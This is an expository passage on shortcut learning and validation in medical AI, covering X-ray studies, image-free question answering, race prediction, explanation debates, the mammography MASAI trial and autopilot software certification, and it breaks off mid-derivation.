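Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained simple networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans. The more than 25,000 images came from a national arthritis study, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The networks reached an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The images carried traces of the clinic and the equipment, which correlated with who the patients were and therefore with what they ate and drank. Hill explains in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that whenever the team blocked one such cue, the network learned another that it had not used before.

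When a network predicts from knee X-rays whether patients drink beer, everyone suspects it used a shortcut, because nobody believes that knees show this. Shortcuts are more dangerous when the claim is plausible, because people are less likely to look for them. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes networks that predict from knee X-rays how much pain a patient feels, and treats this as a real discovery that could help reduce racial disparities in pain. It may well be one, since damaged knees hurt, but a good score can't establish that, because the network that predicted beer drinking also had a respectable score.

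### Answering questions about a missing picture

Newer multimodal models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, take both a picture and a written question, which gives them another source of shortcuts. Developers often test these models with multiple-choice questions from medical journals and examinations, and the wording can give away the answer.

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. GPT-5 got 66% right with the picture and 38% without it, while guessing would get 20%. The researchers then replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, which should make a question easier. With the picture, GPT-5's accuracy rose to 91%. Without it, accuracy fell to 20%, which suggests that GPT-5 had been inferring answers from the original set of options.

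They also took 40 questions and swapped each picture for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. That is a serious failure, although some of the new pictures may have been harder to read. The model was still using the pictures to some extent, because it could have got at most 17% right by repeating its earlier answers.

Later models had the same weakness. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the pictures from six standard tests, three of them medical, without telling the models. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. In a separate test, leading models confidently described the missing pictures more than 60% of the time. The researchers also trained a small language model that could not process images on the questions from a large chest X-ray test. On new questions from that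 test, it beat every leading multimodal model and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, so it would pass any standard that only required a program to match doctors' scores.

Some of the clues are ordinary question-writing faults in the answer options, such as making the correct answer longer than the others. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models did worse when an edit removed such a clue. Across six medical tests, a group of openly available models averaged 63% with the full question, including the picture and answer options, 54% without the picture, and 30% with the answer options alone.

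Better-designed questions help, but they don't show whether a model properly uses the picture it receives. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight openly available systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They then replaced each X-ray with another patient's for which the right answer was the opposite. One medical model answered yes to every question. Four systems did use the image, but after the swap they kept about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong. One of the four received only the image, so it had no question wording to rely on, and it still kept about 40%. Some of the errors therefore come from misreading X-rays rather than ignoring them. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

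The strongest recent models do better on ordinary questions but still fail this kind of test. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers nine of them, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and a version of Gemini 4. They correctly answered 83–89% of the questions that could be answered from the image. When the researchers erased the abnormality from the image, the models still reported it 41–62% of the time. MedScope-4B, a small specialised model, was about as accurate but far more sensitive to the erasure, so the fault can be reduced.

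A doctor can't spot these cases from how confident the model seems. In the chest X-ray study, the systems were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the relevant part of the image than when it didn't. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Conviction Without Evidence* that the stability of a model's verdict is independent of whether it is based on the image.

### Predicting race from an X-ray

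The hardest case to classify is a network that predicts something real that no doctor can see. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally believe is impossible. The networks achieved an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays from collections they had not trained on.

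The researchers looked hard for a shortcut in how the networks predicted race, but never found out what the networks were using. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. Removing bone density information made little difference, and in most cases the networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. They also worked on images from a single hospital and a single type of machine.

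This mechanism seems to be an unfamiliar way of predicting race rather than a defective one, because it works in new places. The result does not extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound at a new institution, but their predictions of race did not carry over well. With these scans, the networks seemed to infer race from other characteristics that differed between racial groups.

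The worry is that radiology software built to find disease will use a patient's race to do so. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier research in which chest X-ray programs wrongly called Black patients and women healthy more often than white patients and men. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* describes networks that researchers first trained to measure breast density and then adapted to predict race, with an AUC of about 0.8. This result shows that information about race was available to the networks, but not that it had affected any measurement of density.

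One way to test whether a program relies on race is to change how much information about race it holds and see whether its errors change. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* did this for programs that detect an enlarged heart. The researchers trained 125 versions, each with a second output for predicting race, and adjusted the training to make race easier or harder to recover from the network's internal features. The more race information a version held, the more its error rates tended to differ between Black and white patients, with a correlation of 0.47. Some versions were fairer than the original and still performed well, so there was little medical reason for the original program to depend on race.

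That dependence looks like a defect. Suppose a program has learned that one group had less heart disease in its training data, so it requires stronger evidence to flag a patient from that group. It will miss more of their disease, and it will do even worse at a hospital where the rates are different. Comparing missed cases by race at several hospitals would reveal this. But the comparison is less reliable if doctors had already underdiagnosed the group, because the program's results would then match labels that are themselves wrong.

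A program could also pass all these tests and still give two patients with the same visible signs different results because of their race. Whether that is permissible depends on what doctors owe patients. American law bans lenders from using race to score applicants, but doctors have debated its use case by case. In 2021, American kidney specialists recommended removing race from the standard formula for kidney function, although including it had originally improved the fit to the data. Removing race from an X-ray program is harder, because there is no race term to delete and the information is spread across the whole image.

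### Four ways to look for a shortcut

External validation at other hospitals exposed the shortcuts in the pneumonia and COVID-19 programs, but it misses any shortcut that is the same everywhere, such as the chest drain. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the angle of the X-ray at new hospitals, so shortcuts may explain part of the performance that remained in Spain. A hospital can learn more from the same data by matching test patients with and without a condition on their characteristics and care. *Who Is the Surgeon Now* (2026) describes a program for detecting hip fractures whose performance collapsed when researchers did this. Matching can only account for recorded differences.

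Masking means covering part of the image. If a program still finds lung disease with the lungs blacked out, it is using something else. *Mask of Truth* reports that masking gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays but showed no sign of one for glaucoma, an eye disease. The method fails when the shortcut lies inside the region that matters, as a chest drain does. It also can't isolate a cue present throughout the image, such as overall sharpness.

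A *saliency map* colours the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Such maps led DeGrave and colleagues to the left-right markers, which they then swapped to test their effect. A map shows which parts of the image mattered, but not what the program detected there. *Mask of Truth* warns that a program may focus on the correct region but use the wrong feature. A map can also make a bad program look credible. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) notes that the network for refried beans came with saliency maps too. A reviewer should therefore use a map to form suspicions and then test them.

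The most direct evidence comes from counterfactual images, which are copies altered in one respect. The marker swap and the erased abnormalities are both examples. *RoentMod* describes software that adds a chosen disease to a normal chest X-ray. When the researchers added one disease, existing programs also raised their estimates for others. Some of this increase may be reasonable, since diseases occur together, but a program meant to detect a visible disease shouldn't report it because a different one is present. The weakness of this method is that the editing software may also change the contrast or leave traces, and the program may be responding to those. Researchers also have to think of a feature before they can alter it.

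A clean result from any of these methods therefore covers only the shortcuts that the method could have found. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, networks built to detect particular cues found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists had assembled, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. Yet one of those three supplied the Spanish COVID-19 images on which DeGrave and colleagues had trained programs that failed elsewhere. Randomised trials, which researchers have now run for mammography software, measure what happens to patients, so researchers don't have to guess the shortcut.

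### When the shortcut is real information

Some of these cues are informative to a doctor. Hospitals use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to reach the radiology department, and these patients are more likely to have pneumonia. Older people were more likely to have COVID-19, and DeGrave accepts that a program that infers this from an X-ray is "not wrong per se". Radiologists also consider the patient's history when they read a scan, and it would be odd to forbid a program to use facts that a good doctor uses.

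Wang and colleagues therefore don't classify any type of cue as a shortcut in every case. A question may be about the chest tube itself, and age or sex may be medically necessary information. For each question, they ask whether the cue lets a model answer without the ability the test is supposed to measure. The same approach works for programs in use. A researcher counting past cases of collapsed lung in an archive could reasonably use a program that looks for drains, but an emergency doctor looking for new cases could not, because the drain appears only after somebody has made the diagnosis.

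Even a legitimate cue can mislead a doctor who doesn't know the program used it. In the two-hospital example, the rule flags 95% of diseased patients and 38% of healthy ones overall, so a flag appears to multiply the odds of disease by 2.5. A doctor at Hospital A already knows that 40% of her patients have the disease. If she treats the flag as new evidence, she will raise her estimate to 63%. But the rule flags everyone at her hospital, so she has counted the hospital's disease rate twice, and the true figure is still 40%.

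The developer can prevent this by entering facts such as age and scanner type separately and telling the doctor that the score includes them. The program can instead report only what is visible in the image and leave the doctor to combine it with those other facts. Both approaches require the developer to know which cues the program uses, and a test score does not show them.

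## Why medicine tests results more than it asks for explanations

A hospital can test whether patients do better when doctors use a program, even if it can't tell which cues the program uses. Researchers have long judged drugs this way, and doctors prescribe some whose effects nobody can fully explain. In 2019 Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that the same standard should apply to medical software, and that insisting on explanations could lead to deaths.

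### London's argument

London begins with why people expect experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer can say why a bridge will stand because engineers know enough about loads and materials to calculate how it will behave. London's first premise is that medicine's theories are much less reliable, even though medicine looks like the same sort of expertise. Researchers have some theory of why each new drug should work, yet about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the final stage of trials fail there. A well-run trial can therefore be better evidence of whether a drug works than the theory that inspired it.

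His second premise is that doctors already work without explanations. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain. Lithium has steadied moods for half a century, and researchers are still unsure why. Doctors can't fully explain their own judgments either. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in a trial, the doctor adjusts the treatment from experience, and an equally qualified colleague might adjust it differently.

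The third premise is that trusting explanations has done harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which removes the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because in theory removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were developing lung cancer and dying at higher rates than the others.

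London concludes that when little is known about causes, validation should come before explanation. A less accurate program misses disease that a better one would find, so he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". He also thinks a program needs more than a good score. He wants regulators to limit each program to a stated task, much as they approve a drug for stated conditions. Before doctors use a program, he wants researchers to test it on varied data and compare it with current care in a trial that measures patient outcomes. Audits should continue afterwards.

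The history shows that a plausible theory can't replace a trial, but an explanation may still be useful to people who are also running trials. The comparison with drugs is also limited, because an aspirin tablet contains the same chemical in every hospital, while a program that relies on a shortcut may work in only some of them. A trial in one hospital is therefore weaker evidence of how software will perform elsewhere than of how aspirin will.

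### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the mid-1990s, an American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another program in the project, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia.

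The rule accurately described the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate to below average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the care that was keeping them alive.

Suppose that 11 in 100 pneumonia patients die overall. Among those with asthma, 5 in 100 die with intensive care, but 25 in 100 would die at home. A program trained on the records would estimate an asthmatic's risk of death at 5%, and it would pass external validation at every hospital that treats asthmatics the same way. Its prediction would become wrong only when a hospital acted on it by sending asthmatics home. Using the program can therefore make future cases differ from the test cases.

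The researchers assumed the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew several ways to correct it but rejected the networks because they couldn't see what else was wrong with them. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive care. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but had a single weight for asthma that anyone could find and change.

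London draws a different lesson. In his view, the model correctly estimated how likely a patient was to die under standard care, and a hospital could use that estimate to find patients who needed more than standard care. The records could not show how any patient would do without treatment, because every outcome partly reflected the care the patient received. London would specify the decision a program will support and validate the program for that decision only. Caruana partly agrees. The slides for his talk *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022) describe the original model as correct for actuarial use but in need of repair before it guides treatment.

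But somebody has to notice that the model is predicting the wrong thing, and here people noticed because they could read a rule. A trial would probably have revealed the problem too, because asthmatics sent home would have died. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, reply to London that accuracy figures can hide shortcuts, and that developers who can inspect a program's reasoning can correct it on a computer far more cheaply than drug companies can correct a drug.

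Later work on the pneumonia records strengthened this reply. Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of the patients with a newer kind of readable model:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the patient's chance of dying, β₀ is a starting value, and each x is a fact such as age or temperature. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one fact raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts. The model is like a scorecard with curves in place of points. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843 and about level with the neural networks, so it was readable with little or no loss of accuracy.

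The new model also treated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana adds heart disease to the list and says he believes the old neural networks had learned these patterns too. Nobody knew this in the 1990s, because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease. Correcting the networks for asthma alone would probably have left other dangerous errors in place.

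But an expert can't get the right numbers by reading a model. To redraw the asthma curve, the expert has to judge how dangerous pneumonia is for an asthmatic who stays at home. The records contain few such patients, so the expert has to rely on medical theory, which London distrusts. The theory is solid for asthma, but for chest pain Caruana and colleagues only suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains the pattern. The repaired model would therefore still need testing for its intended use, as London argues. But his critics are right that someone should read it first, so that fewer patients are harmed while its errors are being found.

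### Explanations added afterwards

The pneumonia model is readable because it uses 46 meaningful facts about each patient. A scan has millions of pixels, and most software that reads scans is a neural network too complex to follow. Developers therefore often add a second program that produces a *post hoc* explanation of the first one's output, such as a saliency map or a short list of influential facts.

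Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that doctors gain only "ersatz understanding" when a second program is used to explain a medical AI's output. The second program typically learns to imitate the first in a simpler form, while the hospital still acts on the first program's output. The imitation can't be perfect, since a perfect one would make the original unnecessary, and a doctor can't tell where the two differ. Changing a few pixels in an image may produce a quite different explanation. After a mistake, an investigator who relies on the explanation may look for the wrong cause.

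Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask for well-designed clinical trials of riskier devices instead. But they make an exception when a program is used for rationing, such as predicting kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. There they would use a readable model from the start, even if it were less accurate, because they think the people who lose out are entitled to rules fixed in advance and open to inspection. So for most diagnosis they accept the fourth premise, that nobody has a claim to more than the right result, but they reject it for rationing.

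*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025; published in the Hastings Center Report in 2026) accepts that post-hoc explanations are approximations but argues that they can still help. Its best evidence is a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they saw saliency maps along with the program's predictions. The radiologists became more likely to follow the program when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another experiment, explanations helped people predict how a change in the input would alter the output. Hatherley and colleagues add that a doctor's stated reasons often don't match how she reached her judgment either, yet her colleagues find them useful.

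They also report much less encouraging results. One explanation method produced reassuring pictures even for untrained networks. In other experiments, explanations made people defer to the software more, or made people and software less accurate together. Hatherley and colleagues suggest making doctors record their own judgment or wait 30 seconds before they see the program's answer.

Senoner's result supports using a saliency map as an aid, much as a trial supports using a drug, but it doesn't make the map evidence that the program's reasoning is sound. Babic and colleagues mainly object to treating it as such evidence. A hospital that wants reassurance about the program itself may learn more from an institutional explanation, which Theunissen and Browning (2022) describe in *Putting explainable AI in context*. It covers how the company designed the program, what it did to avoid bias and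 how it worked with the doctors who would use it.

American law sometimes treats an explanation as a reason to require less testing. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices if a doctor can "independently review the basis" for each recommendation. Software that reads scans doesn't qualify. Yoon and colleagues observe that the exemption moves responsibility from the developer to the doctor. That is reasonable only if the doctor can check the recommendation, and an approximate explanation may not let her.

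A 2018 case shows how unclear responsibility can be. A doctor prescribed two weight-loss drugs that a program had recommended, but they were unsafe for the patient, who died. A court ruled in favour of both the doctor and the software company, but an appeals court later overturned the ruling.

### When the less accurate program might be better

Hatherley has also argued, with Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, that preferring the most accurate program can itself be a lethal prejudice. A program helps patients only through what doctors do with its output. Experts often reject a program's advice after seeing it make even a minor mistake, and they are more likely to if they find it opaque.

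A less accurate program can give patients better care if doctors accept its answers more often. Suppose doctors working alone are right in 80% of cases. An opaque program is right in 90%, but doctors accept its answer only half the time. A readable program is right in 87%, and doctors accept its answer 90% of the time. If doctors choose at random when to accept, they will be right in 85% of cases with the opaque program (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 80) and in 86.3% with the readable one (0.9 × 87 + 0.1 × 80).

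The figures are invented, and real ones could favour either program. Doctors might also trust a readable program too much because its reasons sound sensible. The three philosophers add that the choice may rarely arise, citing Cynthia Rudin's argument that readable models can often match opaque ones in accuracy.

This argument weakens London's claim that a less accurate model puts patients at risk, but it supports the method he recommends. Someone has to test the doctor and the program together and measure what happens to patients. American hospitals used mammography software for more than a decade without good evidence from such tests.

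### Software that marked cancers but didn't help find them

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. A radiologist decided whether any spot needed follow-up. In 2001 radiologists used such software on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for it in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms. By 2015 it cost over $400 million a year.

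In early studies supporting the software, it marked a large share of the known cancers on a selected set of mammograms. But a radiologist would have noticed many of those cancers anyway. The software helps only when it marks a cancer she would have missed and she takes the mark seriously.

False marks make this unlikely. In 2015 the radiologist Constance Lehman and colleagues considered the most optimistic estimate, that the software would help radiologists find 20% more cancers. That would be about one extra cancer per 1,000 women screened, and to find it a radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks. After dismissing that many, the radiologist may well dismiss the mark on the real cancer too.

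Lehman's team then compared 495,818 American screening mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. With the software, radiologists found slightly more growths still confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never have become dangerous, but their detection rate for invasive cancers was no higher.

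The software may even have made some radiologists worse. Among the 107 who read mammograms both ways, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. They may have assumed that unmarked spots were harmless. An earlier study had found that radiologists were less likely to act on certain visible growths if the software had not marked them. Lehman's team advised caution about the difference in sensitivity because it came from a subgroup and nobody had assigned the software at random. Radiologists might have used it more on difficult cases. Even so, a 20% improvement would have been hard to miss in 625,625 mammograms.

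As with credit scoring, the spread of the software was poor evidence that it worked, because Medicare paid for each use whether or not the software helped anyone find a cancer.

### The MASAI trial

In a trial called MASAI, researchers in Sweden asked a better question about the next generation of software, which uses neural networks. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The program also marked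 suspicious spots for the radiologists.

The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a woman's screening finds nothing and before her next one is due. Software does well on this measure only if fewer women go home with a dangerous cancer that screening should have caught. Finding harmless growths, or cancers that radiologists would have found anyway, doesn't improve the result.

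There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than the control group's. AI-supported screening passed because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just below the limit of 1.20.

The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reproduces a press release from The Lancet, nevertheless says that AI reduces them by 12%. That figure comes from 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

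MASAI's results look much better than those for the early software:

| | US, early software | US, no software | MASAI, AI | MASAI, two radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 screened | 4.1 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Only the comparisons within each country are fair. The Americans counted cancers that appeared within a year, for example, while the Swedes waited two years, which gave missed cancers more time to appear.

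The AI group's higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Including interval cancers, the totals were 420 and 355, although random assignment should have made them about equal. The 65 extra cancers all count as successes in the sensitivity figure, but some may be due to chance, others would probably have come to light at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm.

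*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls it reassuring that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That suggests a benefit, but small invasive cancers can also be slow-growing. If AI mostly found cancers early, radiologists should find fewer in the same women at their next screening. The researchers have not yet reported results from those later screenings, or whether AI-supported screening prevents deaths.

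The clearest gain was that radiologists did 44% less screen reading in the AI group, while the women's results were no worse by the trial's standard. That is a good reason for a screening programme short of radiologists to adopt the software, even if it finds no additional dangerous cancers.

### Other hospitals, newer versions and fewer radiologists

The trial gives only indirect evidence about how Transpara works. Because the researchers assigned women at random, the two groups had similar patients and equipment. If the program relied on shortcuts, those shortcuts did not do enough harm at the four Swedish sites to push interval cancers above the limit. Those sites may need to know little more than that. But the trial did not show which features the program uses, so nobody can predict where it will stop working.

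MASAI tested one AI system in one country, on one type of mammography machine, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so they can't check whether the system misses more cancers in some groups than in others. The system's developers built and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, which makes failure elsewhere less likely. A hospital with different machines or less experienced radiologists would still have to check its own results.

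The software has also changed. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, but version 2.1 became available to hospitals in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's final results. The FDA cleared it by a route that usually requires a company to show only that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, as Babic and colleagues note.

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, tested two versions of the model on 117,709 past mammograms from Norway. The newer version was better on average. It gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. It did not improve on the 200 interval cancers, giving a 10 to 89 of them, compared with 90 for the older version.

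Many individual scores changed even though the totals were similar. Of the interval cancers, 23 rose to a score of 10 and 24 fell below it. Eleven cancers that radiologists had found at screening also fell below 10. Under MASAI's rule, one radiologist instead of two would have read the mammograms of women whose scores fell this way. The newer version also gave a score of 10 to more women radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, and nobody yet knows whether it would lead to more false alarms in practice.

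A drug company can't alter a drug's formula after the trial and rely on the old result. Software companies update their products regularly, and following 100,000 women for two years to test each version would be impractical. A hospital can instead run each new version on stored mammograms whose outcomes it knows, as Larsen and colleagues did. That would catch a serious fall in accuracy, but it can't show how radiologists will respond to the new scores and marks. The hospital would also have to keep counting interval cancers after the update.

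A screening programme might also want to save more labour by letting the software clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. In the Norwegian data, about two-thirds of mammograms scored between 1 and 7, which the developer classes as low risk. Version 1.7 of the software gave these scores to 32 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found, and version 2.1 gave them to 10. Some programmes might accept missing 10 cancers in return for so much less reading, particularly if radiologists used the time to find others. The MASAI trial didn't test this approach, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

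## Autopilots and failures too rare to count

The MASAI mammography trial could compare two ways of screening because 175 of the women in it developed interval cancers. A similar trial of the software that flies an airliner, if kept to a practical length, would probably record none of the worst failures, because regulators want these to be so rare that none ever happens to any aircraft of the type. The third premise of the equal-results argument, that there were enough test cases to support the claimed failure rate, is therefore false for a new autopilot. Regulators still approve autopilots, relying largely on evidence about how engineers built them.

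### How an airliner lands itself

An autopilot keeps an aircraft on target, for example at 30,000 feet, by measuring the error many times a second and moving the controls to reduce it. A typical rule is:

command = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt

Here e is the error, and the Ks are constants that engineers choose. The first term makes the correction stronger when the aircraft is further off target. The second builds up if a small error persists, and the third eases the correction as the error shrinks, so that the aircraft doesn't overshoot.

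To land in fog, the autopilot follows radio signals from the runway. One transmitter sends two overlapping beams that carry different tones, and the tones are equally strong only along the runway's centreline. If one tone gets stronger, the aircraft has drifted to that side, and the autopilot steers back. A second transmitter marks the descent path in the same way, usually at an angle of three degrees. At about 50 feet, the autopilot switches to an altimeter that bounces radio waves off the ground, and makes the rate of descent proportional to the height. If the rate per second is a quarter of the height, the aircraft descends at 12.5 feet per second at 50 feet and 5 feet per second at 20 feet. Designers aim slightly below the runway surface, because otherwise the descent would keep slowing and the aircraft would never touch down.

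A pilot lands by looking at the runway and judging height and direction from how its shape changes. The autopilot follows radio beams from transmitters near the runway. It can't detect the runway itself, so it would follow the beams just as accurately if a truck were parked there. Automatic landing is safe partly because controllers keep vehicles off the runway and away from the transmitters, where they could distort the beams.

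The autopilot's mechanism is unfamiliar, but engineers wrote every rule in it and can explain what each one is for. They also install two or three autopilot channels, so that the aircraft can still land if one breaks. This protects well against a broken part but much less against a software error, because identical copies of a program all contain the same error.

### Where one in a billion comes from

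American rules require any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it during the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, derives a maximum failure rate from this requirement. Suppose 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has 10 systems that can each fail catastrophically in 10 ways, there are 100 possible failures to prevent. To keep the expected number of catastrophes across the fleet to about one at most, each failure must happen no more than once in a billion hours.

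In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA worked out how long it would take to test such a claim in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a slightly stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. If failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of at least one in t hours is 1 − e^(−λt). For that chance to be one in a billion when t = 10, λ must be about one in 10 billion, so the average time to a failure is 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing ten copies at once reduces the average wait to about 114,000 years. Even with 10,000 copies it would be about 114 years, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

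A long run without failures is also evidence. If each trial has the same chance p of failing, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of such a run satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is called the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Supporting a failure rate of one in a billion hours at 95% confidence therefore takes about three billion hours without a failure.

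The calculation also assumes that the chance of failure stays the same. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failing. The rule of three would then put its failure rate below one in 11,680 hours, even though it would fail on the next day, 29 February 2020.

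Users may also not know which conditions matter. In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) describes a developer who had designed a program not to depend on GPS and assured assessors that it didn't. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli looked at a program that failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

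Another proposal was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the answer that most versions gave. But in a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, independently written programs failed on the same tests much more often than expected by chance.

### What DO-178C asks for

When testing a system's results cannot establish whether it is safe, aviation relies on *process assurance*, which is evidence about how people specified, built and checked the system. The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA completed in 2011. According to Daniels and Tudor, it made minimal changes to the core of its 1992 predecessor, DO-178B.

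The standard sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could do. The table uses the numbers of objectives that Rushby reports for DO-178B, and DO-178C's totals are slightly different.

| Level | Worst result of a failure | Target rate for that failure, per hour | Objectives in DO-178B | Tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Aircraft can't fly or land safely | 1 in a billion | 66 | Each condition's separate effect on a decision |
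| B | Crew may be unable to cope | 1 in 10 million | 65 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Significantly less margin for safety | 1 in 100,000 | 57 | Every statement |
| D | Slight inconvenience or extra work | Not strict | 28 | The main requirements only |
| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 | Nothing |

At Level D, a company must plan its work, write down what the software should do, test that it does, and track every version. Level C adds a detailed design and code reviews, and engineers must be able to trace each part of the code back to a requirement. At Level B, people who didn't write the software must do more of the checking. Level A also requires engineers to check any machine instructions that the compiler, which translates the code for the computer, has added on its own.

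A simple rule shows how the testing gets stricter. Suppose an aircraft should raise its spoilers, the wing panels that help it slow down after landing, only if both the left and the right wheels are carrying weight. A test with weight on both sides runs every statement. Adding a test with weight on neither side covers both outcomes, raising the spoilers and leaving them down. But a program that mistakenly used "or" instead of "and" would pass both tests. Level A requires a test with weight on only the left wheels and another with weight on only the right, which would expose the mistake.

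Software that passes all this still has no known failure rate. The target rates in the table apply to failures of the aircraft's systems, and DO-178C says that reaching a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software".

### Does a careful process make a safe aircraft?

It isn't obvious why more evidence that a program is correct should mean that it fails less often. Rushby explains the connection by splitting the chance of failure into two parts:

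P(failure) ≤ P(program has a flaw) × P(failure, if it has a flaw)

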